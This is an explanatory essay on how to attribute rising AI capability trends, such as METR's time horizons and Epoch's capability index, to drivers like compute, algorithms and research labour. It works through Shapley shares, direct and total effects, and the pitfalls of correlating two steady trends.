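# Judging what drives AI performance trends without a validated simulator

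## Trends, drivers and the missing simulator

AI systems score higher on tests of ability every year, and people who study them disagree about why. Some point to larger training runs, others to better data or algorithms, or to training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Lately some point to AI tools that speed up the research itself. Attribution means estimating how much of the rise each cause produced. A driver is a factor whose change is said to have caused part of a performance trend. A claim about a driver is a counterfactual claim about how the trend would have gone if that driver had changed differently and the trend's other causes had responded in some specified way. For example, if growth in computing power caused half of the progress since 2023, then there would have been about half as much progress if computing power had stayed at its 2023 level, but nobody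 can observe what would have happened in that case.

In some sciences, researchers can calculate how much each cause contributed to a trend. They have a validated simulator, which is a model of the whole process that has been checked against independent evidence, and they can rerun it with one cause removed. Climate science has something close to this. AI research does not, so claims about drivers rest on weaker methods: comparing curves, running regressions on past models, retraining small models with old methods, looking for historical accidents that changed only one driver, and asking developers what they think happened.

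### The two trends

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the better known of the two trends. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and timed people on most of them. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For every system the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes a person:

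p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and so how much shorter the horizon is at stricter success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the original data. Horizons are measured in human working time, as a gauge of difficulty, and not in the time an AI system can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

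The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days to the whole series, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and reported the trend from three starting years (METR, 2026).

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year (computed from the doubling time) |
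|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× |

News accounts often give four months instead of 89 days, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) does, relaying MIT Technology Review. The starting year probably explains most of the gap, since a fit from 2023 gives 4.3 months and a fit from 2024 gives 2.9. The difference matters a good deal for attribution. At a four-month doubling the drivers have to account for eightfold growth a year, and at 89 days for seventeenfold. (Whether the pace really changed in 2024 is a separate question, though Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, found an acceleration on three measures.)

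A correction in March 2026 is too small to be the explanation, though it is sometimes offered as one. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which flattened every curve a little and inflated the 50% horizons of strong systems (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. METR gave no revised doubling time, but at the 89-day rate there were nearly eight doublings between the start of 2024 and late 2025. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, which would raise the doubling time to roughly 92 days.

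Individual horizons are much less certain than the slope. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out the publicly available tasks, and it treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable. The slope is less affected because the errors are largely shared across systems. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy, every system's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

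A stable slope can still mislead about how much AI systems have improved. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how difficulty for AI systems rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily outside that range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. On METR's enlarged task suite, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of about 60. Much of the growth between them falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so a modest improvement from any driver would have multiplied the time horizon many times over.

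The second trend is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, because any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They suppose that model m scores on benchmark b according to

score = σ(α(C − D))

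where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores on that benchmark respond. Models that took both an easy and a hard test tie the two together, and with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks a computer can solve for all the capabilities and difficulties at once. The method assumes that one number can sum up a model. Ho and colleagues say outright that this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. Claude models, for example, beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images.

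Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, growth has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe that score as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

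The ECI grows linearly and the time horizon exponentially, but they are close to being the same trend. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability, measured on their original scale, predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85). The frontier gained 0.55 units a year on that scale, which their fitted formula converts into horizons 7.6 times longer each year, or a doubling in about four months. An explanation that fits the horizon will therefore tend to fit the ECI too, so the second fit should not count as further confirmation.

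### The candidate drivers

Six factors come up again and again.

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Hardware supply bounds it: Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.
- Inference compute is what a finished model spends on answering. A larger allowance lets it reason for longer or try a problem several times. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures the total supply, which does not reveal how much any one test run consumed.
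- Data covers the text, code and other material a model learns from, including how developers filter it and how much of it other models wrote.
- Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. The field's move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing sequences, to the Transformer is the standard example.
- Post-training is everything a developer does after the first long pass over general data. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check.
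- Research labour is the work of finding improvements. People did nearly all of it until recently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now lists coding agents beside human labour, data and compute as inputs to research.

These drivers overlap, and some act only through others. An extra researcher raises scores only by finding a better algorithm or building a better dataset. Developers use compute both to train the released model and to run the experiments that produce the algorithms. Post-training uses compute, data and algorithms of its own. The percentages for all six therefore need not add up to 100, and anyone who quotes a share for compute has to say whether it includes the discoveries that compute made possible.

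### Putting methods and compute on one scale

Researchers compare better algorithms with bigger computers by expressing an algorithmic improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Epoch AI calls this factor the "compute efficiency gain". Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this factor.

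Suppose an old training recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to score 60% on some test, and a new recipe needs only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same score. The new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If its developer also triples the original compute to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model has an effective compute of 4 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It should perform like an old-recipe model trained with twelve times the original compute. Because the two factors multiply, people use logarithms to divide the credit between them. Compute gets log 3 / log 12, or 44%, and the recipe gets the remaining 56%.

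Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Many sources call it algorithmic progress, although better data produces some of it, perhaps most. Data alone can yield large gains. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that was trained to imitate a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI guesses that software progress as a whole reduces the compute needed tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

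The split above works only if the gain is 4 at every compute budget, and some improvements have gains that change with the budget. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, and a figure for its gain means little without the amount of compute used to measure it. Scale dependence also links the two drivers, because the Transformer would have contributed less if budgets had stayed small.

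### What a validated simulator would supply

AI research lacks a simulator like the ones climate scientists use to attribute warming to its causes. Climate scientists run a model of the atmosphere and oceans with the observed rise in greenhouse gases and again without it, keeping natural influences such as volcanoes and changes in the sun in both runs. The difference between the runs is the model's estimate of the gases' effect, including its pattern as well as its size. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. A pattern that distinguishes one cause from others is called a fingerprint.

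Klaus Hasselmann worked out the statistics in *On the Signal-to-Noise Problem in Atmospheric Response Studies* (1979) and *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-Dependent Climate Change* (1993). In the form that later became standard, researchers regress the observed changes on the simulated fingerprints. A coefficient clearly above zero means the observations contain the fingerprint, and one near one means the simulated fingerprint is about the right size. Researchers use long control runs, in which no outside influence changes, to estimate how much the climate varies on its own and therefore what counts as clearly above zero. The method gives most weight to the parts of the pattern where the signal is large compared with this natural variation.

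The economist Ross McKitrick argued in *Checking for Model Consistency in Optimal Fingerprinting: A Comment* (2022) that Allen and Tett's 1999 paper, which many later studies follow, misstated the conditions under which such a regression gives unbiased answers. He also argued that the paper's test of the leftover errors could not show whether those conditions held. Chen, Chen and Mu replied in *A Statistical Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies* (2024) that the method withstands much of this criticism if two conditions hold, one about how researchers conduct the control runs and the other about how accurate the model is in them. The reply seems good, but the inference still depends on the simulator. Climate scientists can accept that because they have other grounds for trusting the simulator. It uses physics that laboratories established separately, and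 it has passed tests such as predicting the cooling after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991.

### Why AI has no equivalent

Climate scientists can compare the one observed climate history with simulated control runs, but AI researchers have no such runs for the history of AI. If the years since 2019 were repeated, some laboratory might try reasoning training two years earlier, or a promising architecture might fail because no engineer persisted with it. Nobody knows how much the ECI would vary between such histories, so nobody can say how large an effect must be before we can distinguish it from chance.

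Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models spanning six years. The enlarged METR suite covers 14 models, 11 of which were the best available when they appeared. With only about a dozen data points and six drivers that all rose over the same period, many different explanations could fit the trend.

The inputs are also often secret. Epoch AI notes that the training compute of many models is unknown and that public figures on post-training compute are too sparse to show a trend. Giving outsiders access does not fully solve the problem. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining what had sped up Anthropic's progress, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic did so because the details could speed up other developers.

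The measuring instruments change too. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. By METR's February 2026 progress report, the new suite was itself nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented another update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Epoch AI has also changed the statistical basis of its index, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

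Simulations of AI progress do exist. In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investment pays for chips and research that raise effective compute, which determines the share of work AI can do. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, links coding ability to effective compute and lets automated researchers speed up software progress. Both let a user hold one driver fixed and rerun the simulation. The models help work out what a set of beliefs implies, but they cannot show that the beliefs are true, because their builders assumed the links between drivers and performance.

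The earlier example shows the circularity. A simulator could assume that performance depends only on effective compute, that compute triples each year, and that recipes improve fourfold each year. Freezing compute in that simulator lowers growth in the logarithm of effective compute by 44%, which is log 3 / log 12, the same split the builder put in. The run also assumes that recipes would keep improving fourfold a year with no growth in the compute available for experiments, which is one of the main things in dispute. A good fit to past scores would not help much, because several rival structures can fit those scores well once the builder sets their parameters to match.

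Checking forecasts against outcomes is a harder test, and critics have begun to do it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data. It finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either had implied. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI warns that its staff may hand over different tasks as the systems improve. Even if the forecasts did miss badly, that would count against their assumptions as a whole, without showing whether the mistake was in how compute leads to capability, how research labour leads to better algorithms, or how benchmark scores translate to real work.

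## Turning "X drove the trend" into a testable claim

A failed forecast counts against a claim about drivers only if the claim was specific enough to imply something about the forecast. "Compute drove the trend" is usually too vague, because its defenders can decide afterwards which trend they meant, over which years, and compared with what. A testable version specifies all three before anyone looks at the evidence.

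### Outcome, scale and comparison

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression to relate the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The part assigned to compute can differ greatly depending on which question the regression is used to answer.

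| Question | Compute's part in the answer |
|---|---|
| Why do models' scores differ from one another? | 32% of the variation |
| Why did GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, score as high as it did? | 88% of its performance |
| Why did the best score rise from late 2022 to early 2025? | Enough to account for the whole rise |
| Why can much smaller models now reach a score of 15%? | None, since the compute needed fell 50-fold |

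These answers don't contradict each other, but people could quote any of them as "compute's share of progress". The 88% is the hardest to interpret because it is a share of a level, which has to be measured from some starting point. Zero compute can't be that point, because it lies infinitely far down on a logarithmic scale.

A driver's share of a trend also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose that more compute and a better algorithm each add 1 to a model's log-odds of answering correctly, log(p/(1 − p)), and that the model starts at 50%. The first improvement raises its accuracy to 73% and the second to 88%. The two contribute equally in log-odds, but in percentage points whichever came first adds 23 and the other adds 15. Measuring time horizons in minutes favors the later improvement instead. If a horizon grows from 1 minute to 10 and then to 100, the second step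 supplies half of the growth in log time but 91% of the added minutes, so a driver may account for most of the gain in minutes only because it came last.

Some claims also depend on the performance threshold chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how fast better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. That compute halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. Old algorithms might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so using a hard threshold means crediting nearly all the progress to algorithms.

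A claim should also say whether it concerns the level of performance, the slope of the trend or a change in the slope. Suppose training compute grows fourfold every year, while algorithms improve twofold a year until 2024 and fourfold a year afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 67% of the slope before 2024 and 50% after it, but none of the acceleration. Showing that compute explains most of the long-run trend therefore doesn't explain why the trend got steeper.

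### Direct and total effects

If compute had stopped growing in 2023, algorithms might have kept improving at the same pace, or their progress might have slowed because researchers lacked the compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

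Causal theory calls the two cases the total effect and the direct effect. The total effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes and everything downstream responds. The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the intermediate steps stay fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients who get a headache take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect is how much the drug helps people who use aspirin as they normally do. Anyone deciding whether to discourage aspirin needs the drug's direct effect, both with aspirin and without it.

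The direct effect can depend on the value at which the intermediate step is held fixed. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but it has one if aspirin is held at a positive dose. Similarly, anyone making a claim about compute "with algorithms held fixed" has to specify whether they mean the algorithms of 2019 or those of 2025.

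Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put numbers on both effects. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. Experiments raise A, so the growth of A depends on experimental compute, E. After a period of adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Here λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If C and E both grow at rate g, then

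growth rate of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues use ε ≈ 0.454 and λ/β ≈ 0.95. With those values, ten times more compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms stay fixed. Once algorithms have responded, it lengthens the horizon 7.7-fold.

The predicted effect of a slowdown in compute depends on the same distinction. If compute had grown half as fast while algorithms kept their old pace, the formula implies that growth in the horizon would have been 26% lower. If algorithms had slowed along with compute, it would have been 50% lower. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research staff as a second input to algorithms and assume staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, which gives a reduction of about 45%.

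The 50% follows from the model's structure, whatever the values of ε and λ/β. The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. According to the paper, this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep speeding up algorithmic research without more compute.

Some evidence suggests that algorithms depend less on compute than this. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training (the first long pass over general data) behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the original papers. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The true requirements may have been higher, because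 published papers leave out many failed experiments. Barnett notes that they may also have been lower, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The count also gives a minor efficiency trick the same weight as the Transformer.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes the related argument that researchers could still improve models if the total supply of compute froze. That is probably true, but it doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues, whose model also has algorithms improving after a freeze, at a declining rate. The disagreement is over how fast that rate declines, which Barnett's count doesn't measure.

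### Why percentage shares are not unique

Shares are ambiguous whenever causes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. This holds even when compute has no influence on which algorithms people discover.

Suppose training compute rises 1,000-fold and developers also adopt a new training recipe. The recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at the old, small scale and 20 at the new, large scale. In log10 units, compute growth with the old recipe adds 3.0, and the recipe adds 0.3 at small scale or 1.3 at large scale. The final model has 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 times the original's effective compute, a gain of 4.3 units.

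| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to recipe | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then recipe | 3.0 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Recipe first, then compute | 4.0 | 0.3 | 93% |
| Average of both orders | 3.5 | 0.8 | 81% |

In the second row, compute is credited with 4.0 units because the new recipe starts at 0.3 units and ends at 4.3. The rows differ by one unit of progress, which appears only when both changes happen. More data could not settle which change should get the credit for that unit.

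The figures 3.0 and 4.0 are both direct effects of compute, the first with the old recipe and the second with the new. If developers could find the new recipe only because they had more compute for experiments, the total effect of compute is the full 4.3 units, or 100%. That total can validly be split into 3.0 direct and 1.3 indirect, or into 4.0 direct and 0.3 indirect. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) describes this same ambiguity in general terms.

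So the same facts support 70%, 81%, 93% and 100%. The example is invented, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports the same kind of scale dependence in real algorithms.

### Shapley shares

The average in the last row of the table is called a Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. To calculate it, a researcher starts with a model of how performance depends on the drivers, changes one driver at a time from its old value to its new one, and records how much predicted performance changes at each step. They repeat this for every possible order (six with three drivers) and average each driver's contributions. The resulting shares add up to 100% and don't depend on choosing a particular order.

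Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to image classification. Epoch AI summarizes their result as roughly 45% of the improvement coming from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. The split varies a lot with the models compared. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a newer network that used far more compute and data. The choice of scale mattered less, since every share moved by less than three percentage points when Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds.

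Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models released from 2012 to 2023, using a scaling law fitted to past results. They measured how well models predict text and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share was largest between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, at 41%, and smallest between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2, at 5%. Ho and colleagues count larger datasets as part of compute, so these figures are not directly comparable with the ones for vision. On their definition, compute would account for about 55% of the improvement in vision.

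The same paper also estimates that from 2014 to 2023, algorithms multiplied effective compute about 22,000-fold while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth, slightly above the top of the Shapley range. Ho and colleagues warn that the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no gain in their data reaches even 10,000-fold. The two splits differ partly because this one divides growth in effective compute, while the Shapley one divides gains in predicted performance.

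These results are dated. The language study ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training, so we can't use it to determine what drove progress in reasoning models.

A 45% Shapley share for compute doesn't mean that 45% of the progress would have disappeared if compute had stopped growing. In the invented example, compute's share is 81%, but stopping compute growth while keeping the new recipe loses 4.0 of the 4.3 units, or 93%. The recipe's share is 19%, but giving up the recipe while keeping the compute loses 1.3 units, or 30%. The two losses add up to 123% because both include the unit that needs both changes.

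Both published studies represent algorithmic progress as a function of the calendar year, so they can't predict the effect of a cap on compute. A simulator with a fixed rate of recipe improvement has the same limitation.

### A claim template

Whitfill and colleagues write that METR's time-horizon trend is "arguably driven by exponential growth in compute". Their model supplies what that sentence leaves out.

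| Part of the claim | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Outcome and scale | METR's 50% time horizon, in log time |
| Period | 2019 to 2025 |
| Level, slope or change of slope | Slope: one doubling about every 7 months |
| Driver | All research and development compute, for training and for experiments |
| Comparison case | The same years with compute growing at half the rate |
| What responds | Algorithms, which slow down because developers run fewer experiments |
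| Predicted result | One doubling about every 14 months |
| Evidence against it | Among models with the same algorithms, log horizon does not rise in a straight line with log compute; or the horizon keeps its pace long after compute growth changes |

Whitfill and colleagues checked the straight line using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but have nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after also correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

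That check covers only the direct effect. The response of algorithms makes up almost half of the total effect in the model, and the evidence for its size is one estimate of λ/β for OpenAI.

The recent speedup provides a harder test. METR's doubling time for models released since 2024 is less than half its figure for the whole series. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, then the logarithm of compute must also have grown more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole series. If it didn't, compute growth alone can't explain the speedup.

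## Comparing two steady trends

Compute and the time horizon have both grown exponentially for years, and on a logarithmic chart they make nearly parallel lines. Claims about compute usually start from this observation. Compute may well have driven the horizon, but the parallel lines are weak evidence for it, because almost any two steadily growing quantities look like this.

### Why unrelated trends correlate

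The classic example is from Yule (1926), *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, which compared the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against getting such a figure by chance were many millions to one.

Yule thought the correlation was meaningless and traced the mistake to the formula, which treats each year's value as an independent random draw. But both series moved smoothly, so each year's value was close to the last. Over a short stretch, a smooth series is usually either rising or falling. Any two such stretches will correlate strongly, positively if they move in the same direction and negatively if they move in opposite directions.

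He checked this with playing cards. He used random draws to build unrelated series, cut them into stretches of ten points, and calculated 600 correlations between them. When a series tended to keep moving in the same direction, more than a third of the correlations were beyond ±0.9. AI trends behave this way, since one year of growth usually follows another.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, found the same problem in regressions. They simulated pairs of unrelated random walks (series that take a random step each period) and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should produce a false positive one time in twenty, but it did so about three times in four. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the rate rose to 96%, which is worrying for a field with six candidate drivers. Longer series don't necessarily help. Johansen (2007),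 in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, summarizes Yule's result that correlations between some independent series of this type seem never to settle on a value.

Compute and the time horizon are steadier than random walks, which makes a high correlation even easier to get. Suppose two unrelated series each rise in a straight line over 12 points, with random scatter whose standard deviation is a tenth of the total rise. Their expected correlation is about 0.91, entirely because both go up.

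### Differencing and cointegration with a dozen models

The usual remedy is differencing, which means comparing the changes in two series instead of their levels. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the rate of false findings dropped to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one other series for 1947 to 1962. Its corrected R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

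Differencing works less well on two steady trends, because it removes the steady growth that the claim is about. In base-10 logarithms, compute that grows fourfold a year rises by 0.60 every year, and a time horizon that grows 3.3-fold a year rises by 0.52. Neither change varies, so there is nothing to correlate. Real series also fluctuate around their trends, and after differencing, only those fluctuations are left to correlate. Much of the fluctuation in time horizons is measurement error, so a weak correlation between yearly changes wouldn't show that compute doesn't matter.

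A second remedy is to test for cointegration. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them does not wander, so when they drift apart, the gap tends to close. To test this, a researcher regresses one series on the other and checks whether the residuals tend to return to zero.

A dozen frontier models are too few to test whether two series are cointegrated. Suppose they are, and 70% of any gap between them carries over from one model to the next, so gaps close fairly quickly. With 12 models, the standard error on that 70% is about 20 percentage points, so the researcher could not rule out 100%, at which gaps never close. Passing the test would also be weak evidence of a connection, because two series that stay close to straight lines for unrelated reasons keep a steady gap too, once one of them has been rescaled. Adding a time trend to the regression fixes that problem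 but leaves only the fluctuations around the trend to test.

Two steady trends provide little more than two numbers, their growth rates, so any argument that one caused the other must be based on something besides the trends themselves.

### From two growth rates to a causal model

Whitfill and colleagues bring in a theory of research. Their result, that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, follows from two equations and two observed growth rates. The first is Y = F(A × C), where Y is the time horizon, A × C is effective compute (the algorithmic multiplier times training compute), and F can be any smooth function. The second comes from the economics of ideas:

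dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, E is experimental compute, λ sets how much that compute speeds up research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms as k × E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If A grows faster than this, the fraction shrinks and A's growth slows, while the reverse happens if A grows more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any departure from this pace disappears within months.

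In the first equation, the horizon's growth rate is ε times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. The factor ε is an elasticity, meaning the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If C and E grow at the same rate, this gives the earlier formula, with a total elasticity of ε × (1 + λ/β).

ε could still vary with scale. But if the observed growth rates of Y and compute have both been constant, and λ/β is constant, then ε must have been constant too. In that case F is a power law, and growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

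| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The horizon depends only on effective compute | Assumption |
| Experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress | Assumption |
| Training and experimental compute grow at the same rate | Assumption |
| The horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 | METR's measurements |
| OpenAI's research and development compute grew at a constant rate from 2018 to 2025 | Spending data, with some guesswork in converting dollars to FLOP |
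| ε was constant over that period | Deduced from the steps above |
| ε stays constant after 2025 | Extrapolation |

The assumption about experimental compute matters most because it treats a constant ratio as causal. If algorithms instead improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, the horizon would still grow at a constant rate and the chart would show the same two lines. Past trends therefore fit both versions equally well, but halving compute growth would have very different effects in each, as the 50% and 26% reductions in the earlier example showed.

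Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable. In their version with research staff, labour gets about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms. Halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, mainly because OpenAI's staff grew too slowly for labour to contribute much growth. If AI agents made effective research labour grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same formula implies that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only 28%.

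The assumption about equal growth rates is less of a worry. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Each figure covers a single period, so we can't tell from them whether the share is stable. But if training compute grew fivefold a year and experimental compute fourfold, with training at 10% of the total, the formula would understate horizon growth by only about 6%.

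The first assumption leaves out a recent increase in compute used while answering, which Kwa and colleagues note in OpenAI's o1 and o3. Whitfill and colleagues exclude inference from their compute series, so any gain from longer reasoning counts as better algorithms in the model.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

The straight-line check on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families tests whether ε is constant. It is much better evidence than two trends over time, because models within a family differ in compute for reasons unrelated to date.

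Whitfill and colleagues fitted 30 data points with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. The same model could appear once for each benchmark, so the points did not represent 30 separate models.

The way the models were trained may partly explain why the line flattened at the top. All three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were trained on the same text, so the largest had the least data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers used a published formula that predicts a model's training error from its size and the amount of data. They then replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same predicted error. The correction raised the R² from 0.906 to 0.949.

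Some of the flattening remained. A curve fitted the data better than the line did, with an R² of 0.972, and its elasticity fell as compute grew. If that pattern is real, the proportional rule becomes less accurate at larger scales.

Whitfill and colleagues also say that the check does not distinguish their model from any other in which this elasticity is constant. That includes the version where algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of compute.

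### A ratio always exists

Over the period that Whitfill and colleagues studied, the horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year and OpenAI's research and development compute grew at nearly the same rate. Dividing one logarithmic growth rate by the other gives an elasticity of about 1. The same calculation would give an elasticity for any series that grows steadily.

| Supposed driver | Growth per year | Implied elasticity |
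|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development compute | 3.3× | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6× | 2.5 |
| Any series that grows 30% a year | 1.3× | 4.55 |

Each row fits the horizon's average growth perfectly, because the elasticity was calculated to make it fit. Each also leads to the forecast that halving the driver's growth will halve the horizon's growth. The last row could be the sales of an unrelated product. An elasticity as large as 4.55 doesn't rule out a driver, because nobody knows in advance how large a real driver's elasticity should be.

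The ratio becomes informative once other evidence predicts its value, and there is some evidence for compute. The Llama and Qwen families gave ε ≈ 0.454, and a separate estimate for OpenAI gave λ/β ≈ 0.95. These imply a total elasticity of 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89, which is close to the value of about 1 from the trends. Nobody has a comparable calculation that yields the ratio of 2.5 for staff.

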